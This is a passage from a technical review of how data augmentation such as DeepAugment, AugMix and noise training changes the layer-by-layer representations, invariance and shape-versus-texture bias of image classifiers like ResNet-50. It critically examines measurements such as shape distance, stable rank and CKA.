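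Fine-tuning hardly changed the weights but could considerably change accuracy on distorted images. In a larger set of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, some pairs whose weights had a correlation above 99.9% still differed markedly in robustness to distortion. Conversely, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on all eight distortions performed about as well as the copy fine-tuned on them, although their weights were very different. The low correlation between these two is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because filters in separately trained networks often have no one-to-one match.

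Whichever distortion a copy was fine-tuned on, its weights differed most from the original network's in the middle of the network, at the last convolution of the third block in stage 2. This is consistent with the 2023 finding that activations change mainly in deep layers, since changing the weights in stage 2 also changes the activations in stages 3 and 4. However, all the copies came from one original network, so the location could be peculiar to that network.

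Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner then tested whether the changed weights mattered. They copied that one convolution, with about 0.2% of the network's weights, from the network fine-tuned on all eight distortions into the original. Average accuracy over the eight distortions rose from 0.53 to 0.55, with gains on every one. When they copied all the convolutions and left the final linear layer unchanged, the original network performed as well as the fine-tuned one. In this case at least, the gain came from changes in the features, not from the final layer reweighting the old ones.

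The test distortions were the same eight types as in training, so the experiment does not establish that augmentation with unrelated distortions works the same way. But unlike a similarity score, the experiment measures how changing the layer affects accuracy.

### Ordered paths in shape space

He and colleagues asked how a representation changes as an augmentation becomes stronger. They trained the same network several times, adding more noise each time, and compared the resulting representations of the same 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images. They treated each representation as a point, used shape distance to measure how far apart the points were, and connected the points into a path.

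In stage 2 of a ResNet-18, the points for increasing Gaussian noise lay in order along a smooth path, but only after the alignment described above. Patch Gaussian has two settings, the width of the patch and the strength of the noise inside it, and its points formed an ordered surface. The order was regular enough for a linear model to predict the noise level or patch size used to train a network. He and colleagues fitted the model to the aligned representations of all the networks except one, predicted the setting for that one, and repeated this for each network. The predictions were close to the true values. Training with noise therefore detectably changes how a network represents photographs that contain no added noise.

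They found similar structure with different seeds and in other architectures, including VGG, DenseNet and a vision transformer. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 with Cutout squares of different sizes and again found an orderly arrangement in stage 2 and after average pooling. This is their only ImageNet experiment, and because it used fine-tuning, it doesn't show what happens to early layers when a network is trained on ImageNet from scratch.

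At a strength of about 0.2, patch Gaussian noise begins to move the representation further than a change of random seed does. Below that strength, augmentation could still move the representation in an orderly direction, but no further than another seed would. This order is visible only when several strengths are compared, so a single pair of networks cannot reveal it.

For their broadest comparison, He and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with eight augmentations, one at a time, at four strengths each.

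| Augmentation | Strengths |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Up to 4, 12, 18 or 24 degrees either way |
| Shear | Up to 4, 12, 18 or 24 degrees either way |
| Colour jitter | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, with a quarter of that for hue |
| Grayscale | 3, 5, 8 or 10% of images |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 or 0.04 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 5, 10, 15 or 20% of pixels |
| Random crop | Scale of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 |
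| Cutout | Squares 2, 4, 6 or 8 pixels wide |

Most of these changes are mild. The strongest Gaussian noise covers the whole image instead of a patch, but its standard deviation is a fifth of that at which patch Gaussian began to exceed the seed difference. Random cropping also counts as an augmentation here, but the baseline networks in DeepAugment's ImageNet comparisons already use it, so the reference network in this experiment had less augmentation than an ordinary baseline.

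### Angles between the paths

All eight paths begin at the network trained without augmentation, so He and colleagues could measure the angle between any two. An angle near 0 degrees would mean that two augmentations change the representation in the same way, and 90 degrees that their changes are unrelated. Averaged over the four strengths, the angles ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. The paths grouped somewhat by type, with geometric changes, colour changes, noise and occlusion (hiding part of the image) tending to go in different directions.

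He and colleagues suggest that even these wide angles may indicate a meaningful similarity. Two random directions in their space, which has about a million dimensions, are almost always very close to 90 degrees apart, so an angle of 60 degrees would be far too small to be a coincidence.

This argument overlooks that the two directions share a starting point, which is itself the result of one training run. Suppose augmentation had no effect at all, and each network differed from a common average only by its own random deviation. Call the deviations b for the reference network and a₁ and a₂ for the other two, and let them all have the same length and be at right angles to each other. The paths then have the directions a₁ − b and a₂ − b, and the cosine of the angle between them is

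(a₁ − b) · (a₂ − b) / (‖a₁ − b‖ ‖a₂ − b‖) = ‖b‖² / (2‖b‖²) = ½

which is an angle of 60 degrees. The three networks are the corners of an equilateral triangle. On a curved surface, the angle is somewhat larger. An equilateral triangle on a sphere of radius 1 has angles of about 62 degrees if its sides are 0.5 long and about 70 degrees if they are 1.

Chance differences between training runs could therefore explain much of the measured range, perhaps together with separate effects of each augmentation, which would push the angle towards 90 degrees. The angles alone do not show that any two augmentations share an effect. A better baseline than 90 degrees would be the angle between the directions from one unaugmented network to two others trained with new seeds. The grouping by type is stronger evidence that the augmentations differ in their effects, because chance differences would not separate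 geometric changes from colour changes.

Pairs of augmentations with wider angles also tended to gain more accuracy from ensembling, whether the angles were measured at stage 2 or at the layer after average pooling. He and colleagues combined the networks from two paths into an ensemble, which averages their predicted probabilities. If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the averages are 0.65 and 0.35, so the ensemble picks the correct class. They measured the gain as the ensemble's accuracy minus the average accuracy of its members.

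An ensemble can correct mistakes only if its members make different ones, so the result suggests that networks whose representations have moved in different directions also misclassify different images. Eight augmentations make 28 pairs, but each augmentation appears in seven of them, so a single unusual one could account for much of the correlation. The accuracies are also for clean test images. The ensemble result concerns networks trained separately, so it differs from the finding on ImageNet-R that training one network with both DeepAugment and AugMix reduces errors by nearly the sum of their separate gains.

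### Which photographs move

Shape distance gives one number for 10,000 images, and a few images could be responsible for much of it. Once two representations are aligned, He and colleagues can also subtract one from the other and see how far each image has moved. If Z_X and Z_Y are the centred and rescaled matrices and O is the rotation or reflection that fits Z_Y to Z_X best, the movements are the rows of

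ΔZ = Z_X − Z_Y O

For example, an image might be at (0.006, 0.008) in the unaugmented network and at (0.009, 0.012) in the augmented one. It has moved by 0.005, directly away from the origin, which is the average of all the images. He et al. call such an image expanded, because the features that set it apart from the average have become stronger. They call an image that moves towards the origin contracted.

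One study compared a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation with one trained with 3% of its images in grayscale. In both stage 2 and the layer after average pooling, the representations of a few images moved much more or much less than the rest. In stage 2, the images whose representations moved most tended to share simple visual properties, such as bright background colours or diagonal edges. The link with colour makes sense because grayscale removes colour, but the link with diagonal edges is harder to explain.

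After average pooling, the changes in representation were concentrated in fewer directions, but the images whose representations moved most had no obvious property in common. Late layers mostly represent class, so the changes there may depend on how similar an image is to other classes, which is hard to judge by eye. Other augmentations, including shear and Gaussian noise, also affected different images at different depths.

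These observations come from looking at the images, and people easily find patterns in a few dozen images. Converting 3% of images to grayscale is also a very weak augmentation, so some of the movement may be chance variation between two training runs. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would show whether the same images move each time.

### AugMix, PRIME and DeepAugment

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later measured the layers of AugMix networks while developing a method that modifies only a network's first layers, early in training. The method keeps the half of the filters whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the other half with shuffled and flipped or transposed copies of the filters it kept. Training then continues as usual.

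They calculated CKA between clean and corrupted images within the same ResNet-50, at depths from the first layer to the 49th. Their method raised CKA at every depth, both with ordinary training and with AugMix. Changing the first filters can affect the whole network, although the later layers also had the rest of training to adapt to them. A difference in stage 4 may have begun in the first convolution, and a layer-by-layer CKA curve alone cannot show where it began.

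More stable layers accompanied better results on some corruptions but not others. Adding the method to AugMix lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1, but the corresponding score on ImageNet-C̄ worsened slightly, from 74.8 to 75.4, and clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.9%. The experiment did not measure the effect of AugMix itself. The AugMix network was much less robust than the one Hendrycks and colleagues trained, which had an mCE of 65.3, so its layers may differ from those of a network trained with the original AugMix recipe.

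*PRIME* (2021) passes images altered by PRIME, AugMix and DeepAugment through one fixed ResNet-50 and measures how widely the resulting features vary. Features from PRIME's images varied most. However, PRIME and AugMix each supplied 100 versions of every photograph, while DeepAugment supplied only the original and its two saved copies, so the result reflects how DeepAugment stores its images as well as the distortions themselves. The comparison does not examine networks trained on the augmented images, so it does not show which layers change during such training.

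The two main studies support a few expectations about DeepAugment. It probably changes the representation of clean photographs more than changing the random seed does, at least near the end of the network, because it alters images far more than most of the augmentations that He and colleagues tested. The clean photographs in its training set might limit that change. Its effect on early layers should depend on whether training starts from random or pretrained weights. Since different types of augmentation tend to move representations in different directions, DeepAugment and AugMix could well produce different changes, although nobody has measured the angle between their paths.

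The studies do not support a prediction about which of ResNet-50's four stages DeepAugment changes most. He et al. limit their claims to classical augmentations and leave larger models and learned augmentation policies to later work. DeepAugment also has no single strength setting that could be increased in steps to trace a path.

Both studies also used clean images, so they could miss changes in how a stage responds to noise or pixelation, where DeepAugment helps most. Detecting those changes requires altering an image and tracking the effect through the layers. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to measure stable rank in networks, including one trained with DeepAugment.

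## Whether augmentation makes layers ignore image changes or keep them apart

Training a network on altered copies of a photograph does not require its earlier layers to discard the alterations, because the classification loss depends only on the final output. If blurred, recoloured and rotated dogs all have the label "dog", the earlier layers can still represent blur, colour and angle. This differs from a common explanation of augmentation, that it makes the layers map all the copies to nearly the same point. Hernández-García (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, found that the activations of trained convolutional networks were not robust to the kinds of alteration that augmentation commonly uses. The paper added a training objective that pulls the activations of altered copies together, which lengthened training by about 10% and left accuracy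 much the same.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let h(x) be the activations that a layer produces for an image x, and T(x) the image after some alteration. The layer is invariant to T if, for every image,

h(T(x)) = h(x)

It is equivariant if the activations change in a predictable way. In the simplest case this means

h(T(x)) = M · h(x)

where the matrix M depends on the alteration but is the same for every image. Invariance is the special case in which M changes nothing.

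The maps in stage 1 of ResNet-50 are a quarter as wide as the image, so moving a dog four pixels to the right moves the pattern in every map one position to the right, apart from effects at the edges. Stage 1 is therefore equivariant to this shift and keeps the dog's position. Average pooling later removes the position, because a map's mean is the same wherever the pattern lies. A network's output can therefore be nearly invariant to shifts even if none of its stages is.

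A network's output can be invariant without its layers being equivariant. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which the network averages two numbers, so swapping them doesn't change the output. Suppose the first layer doubles the first number, and the second layer adds the first number to twice the second and divides by four. The input (3, 1) becomes (6, 1) and then 2. The swapped input (1, 3) becomes (2, 3) and then also 2. The hidden values (6, 1) and (2, 3) are neither equal nor swapped copies of each other.

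If a layer is exactly invariant to an image change, every later layer is too, because it receives the same input with or without the change. But in practice layers are only approximately invariant, and later layers can enlarge the small differences that remain.

### Neural frames and stable rank

For a shift or a rotation, a researcher can guess what M should be. Nobody knows what a change of hue should do to the channels of stage 3, and DeepAugment's distortions are harder still. Kvinge and colleagues avoid this problem with neural frames, which record how a layer's activations move when one image changes slightly in several ways. Their procedure has five steps:

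1. Choose a photograph and make 19 slightly altered copies.
2. Run the original and the copies through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the original's activations from each copy's. The 19 differences are the directions in which the layer moves, and they approximate derivatives.
4. Stack the 19 differences in a matrix.
5. Compute the matrix's singular values and, from them, its stable rank.

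The alterations include JPEG compression, blur, cropping by a pixel, rotation by two degrees, and small changes in brightness (a 2% increase), contrast, hue, saturation and sharpness. Some operations have several versions, such as rotation about three different points. Three points are enough because a flat image can rotate and shift in only three independent ways, so a small rotation about any fourth point is a weighted sum of the other three. Some exact settings are uncertain, since an appendix describes a rotation of five degrees instead of two.

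The ordinary rank of the matrix would count the independent directions, but it is useless here because the slightest numerical noise makes all 19 directions independent. Stable rank gives little weight to small directions. With the singular values in descending order, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, it is

r = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₁₉²) / σ₁²

The result is 1 if all the movements lie along one line, and 19 if they are equally large and at right angles to each other. With only three alterations, singular values of 4, 2 and 2 give (16 + 4 + 4) / 16 = 1.5. Values of 4, 3 and 3 give (16 + 9 + 9) / 16 = 2.125, which is higher because the layer's response is spread more evenly over the three directions.

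Before comparing training methods, Kvinge and colleagues tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 responds differently to natural and random changes in 40 randomly chosen ImageNet images. Frames made from Gaussian noise began with a much higher stable rank than those made from augmentations, since random directions are nearly perpendicular, but their rank fell quickly inside the network. The augmentation frames mostly kept their stable rank until the final classification layer.

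That difference could have come from how the 19 directions are arranged rather than what they depict. Kvinge and colleagues therefore rotated each augmentation frame at random in pixel space, which kept the directions' lengths and the angles between them but turned the alterations into meaningless patterns. The network collapsed these frames much as it collapsed noise. It evidently responds differently to plausible changes in a photograph than to meaningless ones, even when the changes are very small.

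### The measurement of a DeepAugment network

Kvinge and colleagues then measured ResNet-50s trained with PRIME, DeepAugment and Stylized ImageNet. They write "Deep Augmentation" but cite the paper that introduced DeepAugment, so they do not mean the similarly named dropout method. They measured at the end of each of the four stages, at the layer after average pooling, and at the output. This is apparently the only published layer-by-layer measurement of a network trained with DeepAugment.

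The heavily augmented networks generally had a higher stable rank than the baseline. A lower stable rank would be expected if augmentation had made the layers merge altered copies of an image. Kvinge and colleagues infer that these networks learn more distinct representations of the altered copies and merge them only in the final layers.

The evidence is a set of curves averaged over 40 images, with bands that show the uncertainty from the choice of images but not the variation between training runs. Because there is only one network per method, random seeds might explain some of the differences, although they're less likely to explain why three different methods all moved the curves in the same direction.

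Training length could also matter, because the DeepAugment network may have trained for longer than the baseline. When Kvinge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet from scratch, the stable rank of its augmentation frames generally rose during training. It went from about 1.5 to 3.5 after average pooling and from about 3.5 to 4 in stage 1. However, the run lasted only about 16 epochs, so it does not show whether stable rank is still rising at the end of a full-length run.

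Networks with higher stable rank also tended to be more accurate. This correlation probably cannot explain the whole result, because DeepAugment improves clean accuracy only slightly and style transfer usually lowers it.

The depth at which the collapse occurs is weak evidence about augmentation, because every convolutional network and transformer that Kvinge and colleagues plotted, including those without heavy augmentation, had a fairly flat curve over most of its depth and a steep fall at the end. They suggest that shortcut connections partly explain this, since these pass most of the movement on from block to block. Average pooling may also contribute to the fall at the end, since it removes differences in position regardless of the training images.

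### What stable rank leaves out

Stable rank measures how evenly the movements are spread, but not how large they are. If a layer shrinks all its movements to a tenth of their size, it becomes much more invariant, but its stable rank stays the same. The table gives the stable rank for several sets of three singular values, along with the overall size of the movements (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values).

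| Singular values | Stable rank | Overall size |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 2.125 | 5.8 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.49 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 3.5 |

The last row counts most against the inference that the layers keep altered versions further apart. Compared with the first row, the layer responds half as strongly to the alteration that affected it most and just as strongly to the others. Its stable rank doubles even though it has become more invariant. Heavy augmentation could well have this effect, because a network can reduce its training loss most easily by suppressing its response to the alterations that affect it most.

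The strength of each alteration also affects the result. With singular values of 20, 2 and 2, the stable rank is only 1.02, so one strong alteration can hide what happens to the others. The 19 settings are not obviously equal in strength. A sigmoid correction with the listed settings changes a black pixel from 0 to 0.08 and a white pixel from 1 to 0.92, while the brightness change moves no pixel by more than 0.02.

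The frames also contain none of DeepAugment's own distortions. A DeepAugment network could merge images distorted by damaged EDSR and CAE networks while keeping small crops and hue changes apart, and the measurement would detect only its response to the crops and hue changes. The alterations in the frames are also much smaller than those used in training, so the measurement doesn't show how the layers respond to the larger changes.

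Deciding between the two views would require measuring the size of the movements at each stage. The raw size is not enough, because it depends on the scale of the activations, which the next layer's weights can offset. As Kvinge and colleagues argue in their study of invariance, the movement has to be divided by the distance between different photographs at the same layer:

relative movement = average of ‖h(T(x)) − h(x)‖ / average of ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

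Here x and x′ are two different photographs. Suppose blurring moves the activations at some stage by 3 in both a baseline and an augmented network, but photographs are on average 10 apart in the baseline and 30 apart in the augmented network. The relative movements are 0.3 and 0.1. The augmented network is more invariant in the sense that matters for classification, because blurring moves a photograph by a smaller fraction of the average distance between photographs.

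For DeepAugment, the experiment would compare several networks trained with it against several baselines trained for equally long, using both the 19 small alterations and new DeepAugment distortions. If the relative movement fell below the baseline's only after stage 4, Kvinge and colleagues would be right about where the merging happens. If it fell below from stage 1 onwards, the common view would be more accurate, even if the stable rank were higher. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

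*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis on learned invariance, compares how sensitive activations are to changes that preserve the label with how sensitive they are to generic changes to the input. In the deep networks it examines, invariance developed gradually from layer to layer.

### Adversarial training

Kvinge and colleagues also measured adversarially trained ResNet-50s, each with a different limit, ε, on the size of the misleading pixel changes in its training images.

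As ε increased, the stable rank of the augmentation frames generally fell slightly, most clearly in the earlier layers, while that of the noise frames generally rose. Kvinge and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which adversarial training preserves noise but loses some of the more meaningful changes, and they connect it to the loss of ordinary accuracy that often accompanies adversarial training. Heavy augmentation also aims at robustness, but it raises the stable rank of natural alterations.

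This interpretation has the same weakness. Adversarial training penalizes a network for responding strongly to small pixel changes, so noise should move its activations less. The rise in stable rank is compatible with that, because training against the most damaging direction should shrink the largest singular value first, making the values more equal, as in the last row of the table. The noise may be represented more evenly but also much more weakly.

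Modas argues in his thesis that classifiers strongly tend to become invariant to features that do not help separate the classes, and that adversarial training exploits this tendency. This fits the idea that layers ignore image changes better than the idea that they keep them apart. His evidence comes from how far images lie from the boundaries between classes, so it concerns the network's decisions and does not show which layers are responsible.

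### Frame CKA: how much one layer differs from the next

CKA normally compares how two layers arrange a set of images. Kvinge and colleagues adapted it to compare how two layers arrange the 19 movements of a single image. This frame CKA is close to 1 if, for example, in both layers, brightness and contrast changes move the activations in similar directions and rotation moves them in a different direction.

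The comparison covered every pair of layers within each of three networks: a baseline ResNet-50, a DeepAugment network and an adversarially trained network with ε = 5. Layers differed more from one another in the DeepAugment network than in the baseline, and they appeared to differ even more in the adversarially trained network.

DeepAugment therefore seems to make a network transform its responses to small image changes more between stages. This result can't be used to tell whether the responses also shrink, because CKA, like stable rank, ignores overall size. The network could also be merging the changes gradually. If stage 2 suppressed the response to blur and stage 3 the response to hue, the responses would be arranged differently at each stage, and frame CKA between the stages would fall.

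Frame CKA is also computed from only 19 rows, compared with thousands of images for ordinary CKA, and small samples can inflate CKA scores. This problem affects both the baseline and the augmented network, so it distorts their absolute scores more than the comparison between them.

Comparing stages within a network cannot show where DeepAugment differs from the baseline. Finding that stage would require measuring the frame CKA between the two networks at the same stage. Kvinge and colleagues compared different adversarially trained networks and found that the layers of a network with ε = 5 were more similar to those of a network with ε = 3 than to those of a network with ε = 0.1. Strong adversarial training therefore seems to lead to a common way of representing small changes. They report no such comparison for heavy augmentation.

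### Measuring invariance layer by layer

More direct evidence of how far image changes move a layer's features exists for milder augmentation. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) reports the average difference between a layer's features for original and altered images in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The paper divides the difference in a network trained with the augmentation by the difference in a network trained without any. A ratio below 1 means augmentation has made the layer more invariant to the alteration. For example, if an alteration moves the features by 1.2 with augmentation and by 2 without, the ratio is 0.6.

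Averaged over ten trials, the ratio was below 1 in all but the first one or two layers. Invariance increased most steeply in the first block of layers and again at the final average pooling. This contradicts the idea that altered versions of an image merge only at the end, at least for a small network tested on the same alterations it was trained on. If the average difference is a raw distance, the scale of the activations could explain part of the effect, but scale alone is unlikely to explain a ratio below 1 in nearly every layer.

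The result conflicts with what Kvinge and colleagues infer from the stable ranks, but not with the stable ranks themselves. An augmented network could reduce the movements of its representations from the first stage onwards and still spread the remaining movement over more directions.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, measure the two properties separately. For each layer they build a matrix from the activations for the original images and another for the altered images, with a row for every position in the map and a column for every combination of image and channel. Canonical correlation analysis then finds pairs of spatial patterns, one from each matrix, whose strengths rise and fall together. If ρᵢ is the correlation for pair i, and cᵢ is the cosine between its two patterns, ignoring the sign, the scores are

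equivariance = average of ρᵢ

invariance = average of ρᵢ · cᵢ

If two pairs have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 and cosines of 1 and 0.2, the equivariance score is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7 and the invariance score is (0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.5. A high equivariance score means that the spatial information is still present, possibly in another position, while a high invariance score means that it is also in the same position.

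Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with and without random rotations of up to 15 degrees, small shifts and small changes of scale, and tested them on the same kinds of change. In both networks, equivariance fell with depth while invariance rose. Augmentation raised both scores in the deep layers. Equivariance there went from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer went from about 0.28 to 0.41. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 followed the same pattern.

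Part of the difference in invariance could be chance, since in another of their experiments a ResNet-18 with standard training reached an invariance of 0.34 in its deepest layer. Still, the direction of the result means that a layer can respond more similarly to an image and its rotated copy while retaining more information about how they differ. Lin and colleagues also found that augmentation strengthened invariance throughout the network's depth.

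They cite a study of invariance by Kvinge and colleagues in support of late merging. Kvinge's group trained ten small convolutional networks with six blocks each on randomly rotated handwritten digits, and ten more whose blocks are equivariant to rotation by design. They left out the digit 9, which looks like an upside-down 6. Both kinds of network reached more than 98% accuracy. To measure equivariance, they compared each channel's map for a rotated digit with the rotated map for the original digit.

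Apart from a small jump at the start of training, no block of the ordinary networks became more equivariant in this sense. The features just before the final linear layer and the output probabilities did become more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks achieve invariance mainly in their final layers.

However, they tested only whether the middle blocks' maps rotated along with the image, not whether the blocks were invariant. The test would miss a block that was partly invariant, or equivariant in some other way. They partly checked for other kinds of equivariance by looking in an AlexNet for filters that were rotated copies of other filters, as in networks built to be equivariant. They found no sign that augmentation had produced any.

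They also found that a layer can gain relative invariance either by pulling altered copies of an image closer together or by moving different images further apart. By an angle-based version of their measure, the ordinary networks were more invariant than the specially designed ones, but only when the researchers divided by the distance between different images. The ordinary networks had apparently learned to move different digits further apart rather than to pull the rotated copies of each digit closer together. Even the last layer can therefore become more invariant in this relative sense while keeping altered versions of an image apart.

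The same study also compares networks trained with and without rotation, but this comparison is harder to use. Kvinge and colleagues write that the networks trained without augmentation had lower deviation, meaning more invariance, and then treat this as the expected result. They probably swapped "with" and "without", but this can't be confirmed from the text alone.

### Predictable movement without a known rule

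A test for equivariance can easily go wrong. For example, when an image is rotated 180 degrees, the output map of a filter that detects vertical edges rotates too, but every value also changes sign because the light and dark sides of each edge have swapped. This change is predictable, but a test that accounts only for the rotation would show a large error.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, confirmed this with all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. They measured how much information the filter's outputs for the original and rotated images share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 1 for a 180-degree rotation and about 0.20 for a 90-degree rotation, which turns vertical edges into horizontal ones. They also found that Lin and colleagues' equivariance score wrongly treats information as lost when an alteration moves it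 between channels. This would matter for DeepAugment, because its colour changes probably affect which channels respond as much as where they respond.

Shared information is impractical to compute for real layers, so Schlesinger and colleagues measured the CKA between a layer's activations for the original images and for the altered ones. CKA ignores rotations and reflections of the activation space, so using it doesn't require knowing in advance how the alteration should move the activations. They trained ordinary networks of several types, with ten seeds for each combination of dataset and network, on tasks that included recognizing images, colouring them and predicting the flow of a fluid. Augmentation with rotations raised the last layer's CKA in most tasks. Colouring was an exception, perhaps because it relies more on texture than on position.

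A high CKA cannot show whether a layer is invariant or equivariant, since both give a score of 1. CKA and the relative movement together would distinguish the main possibilities.

| What the layer does with an alteration | Relative movement | CKA between original and altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Moves every image in the same predictable way | Large | Near 1 |
| Moves each image differently | Large | Low |

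The low CKA in the last row does not necessarily mean that information was lost, since Schlesinger and colleagues brought CKA close to its chance level just by relabelling a filter's outputs. As noted earlier, Yang and colleagues' changes to the first filters raised CKA between clean and corrupted images at every depth. That result belongs in one of the first two rows, but determining which one requires the size of the movements.

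### Invariance on unfamiliar images

A layer that has become invariant to an alteration on images like those used in training may not be invariant to it on other images. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) tested this for shifts on CIFAR-10. An image can be shifted in different ways, such as moving a crop within a larger picture or shrinking the picture and placing it on a black background. Augmentation mainly increased invariance for images made in the same way as the training images, and there was no evidence of a general invariance to shifts.

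Kvinge and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with their digit networks. They tested the rotation invariance of the last features on noisy, blurred and inverted digits, on characters from other alphabets, and on grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The features were considerably more invariant than those of a network with random weights. They took this as evidence that invariance learned through augmentation carries over mildly to new kinds of image. A network trained on the same digits without rotation would have been a better comparison, because it would separate the effect of augmentation from the effect of training in general.

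Invariance is not valuable in itself. The random networks' output probabilities were more invariant to rotation than those of any trained network in the comparison, probably because the random networks barely responded to the image. Similarly, a drop in relative movement in a DeepAugment network would help only if the layer still separated the classes, and only for alterations that occur in the shifted images. DeepAugment brought no average gain on seven of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C̄, which suggests that whatever invariance it produces is fairly specific.

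## Texture, shape and spatial frequency in the learned features

A classifier can recognize a cat by its outline, fur, colours or some mixture of these. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute DeepAugment's gains on renditions to the network relying less on texture after training on distorted textures. Stable rank and CKA cannot test this explanation because they use only the activations, not what in the image produced them. Testing it requires images in which texture and shape vary separately.

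### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to combine a photograph of one object with a close-up of the surface of another, producing images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made five images for each pairing of a shape with a texture from 16 broad categories, for a total of 1,280. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these and conflicted in the other 1,200.

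Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Suppose a network's prediction matches the shape in 210 images, the texture in 740 and neither in 250. Its shape bias is 210 / (210 + 740), or 0.22. A network with a low shape bias has a texture bias.

The baseline ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1%. For the image of a cat with elephant skin, it assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Other networks' shape bias ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet), while that of ten human participants was 95.9%. People still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues told them to click on the texture.

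The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category, so it measures which of the two a network prefers, not how well it recognizes them. A network that names 20 shapes and 20 textures correctly has the same shape bias as one that names 500 of each.

### Training on paintings

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet alone, and its shape bias rose to 81%. To check that stylization removed texture as a clue, they used BagNets, networks that see an image only through small patches. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10.0% of stylized ones.

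They attributed the stylized network's resistance to many distortions to its use of shape, reasoning that noise, rain and snow disturb texture more than outlines. Their own results on ImageNet-C only partly fit this explanation.

| Training images (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylized | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Stylized and ordinary | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Stylized and ordinary, then ordinary only | 76.7 | 73.8 |

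The network with a shape bias of 81% did no better than the baseline on average. It did better on noise but much worse on brightness, where its corruption error rose from 57 to 79, and on defocus blur, where it rose from 75 to 89. The network also lost 16 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, which raises mean corruption error (mCE) too, so it is not a clean counterexample.

### The texture argument for DeepAugment

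The argument that Hendrycks and colleagues draw from ImageNet-R has four steps:

1. Networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on texture.
2. Renditions replace an object's natural texture, so these networks often fail on them.
3. Diverse augmentation, including DeepAugment, often distorts texture during training.
4. Networks trained with it therefore rely less on texture, and this is why they recognize more renditions.

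The cue-conflict test supports the first step, and the images make the second and third plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues inferred the fourth, the change in texture bias, from the error rates they measured on renditions. But an augmented network could also improve on renditions by learning more flexible texture features, so that it still recognizes painted fur as fur.

They make the same inference about larger networks, which also do better on renditions. The cue-conflict results are some evidence against this inference, since Geirhos and colleagues found a texture bias in ResNet-152 as well.

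The failure on French shopfronts fits the argument, because a different building style is not mainly a change of texture. But the result is also consistent with another explanation from Hendrycks and colleagues, that existing augmentations are not diverse enough to imitate changes such as new building styles.

### The shape bias of a DeepAugment network

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) ran the cue-conflict test on 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, and evaluated them all with the same software and image processing. The table shows eight of these networks in order of shape bias. The last two columns give accuracy on renditions and on corruptions, each divided by clean accuracy. The corruption figures are averages over ImageNet-C's 15 standard corruptions and its four extra ones.

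| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R / clean | ImageNet-C / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 80.3 | 41.6 | 50.0 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Baseline | 0.21 | 76.2 | 36.2 | 41.1 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| AugMix | 0.30 | 77.5 | 41.0 | 50.8 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| DeepAugment | 0.39 | 76.7 | 42.3 | 54.4 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
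| Noisy images | 0.51 | 67.2 | 36.6 | 44.4 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8 | 46.8 | 59.5 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 0.72 | 54.5 | 34.8 | 28.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Stylized ImageNet only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

DeepAugment nearly doubles the shape bias, from 0.21 to 0.39, and adding AugMix raises it to 0.52, so Hendrycks and colleagues were right that these methods reduce texture bias. But the DeepAugment network still classifies by texture in about 61% of the cases where its answer matches either cue, and even the combined network's shape bias is far below the human level.

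It is less clear whether the lower texture bias causes the gain on renditions. The network trained on noisy images has almost the same shape bias as the combined network, but its accuracy on renditions is ten percentage points lower. The modern recipe, which includes longer training and stronger regularization, lowers the shape bias but still comes within a percentage point of DeepAugment's accuracy on renditions.

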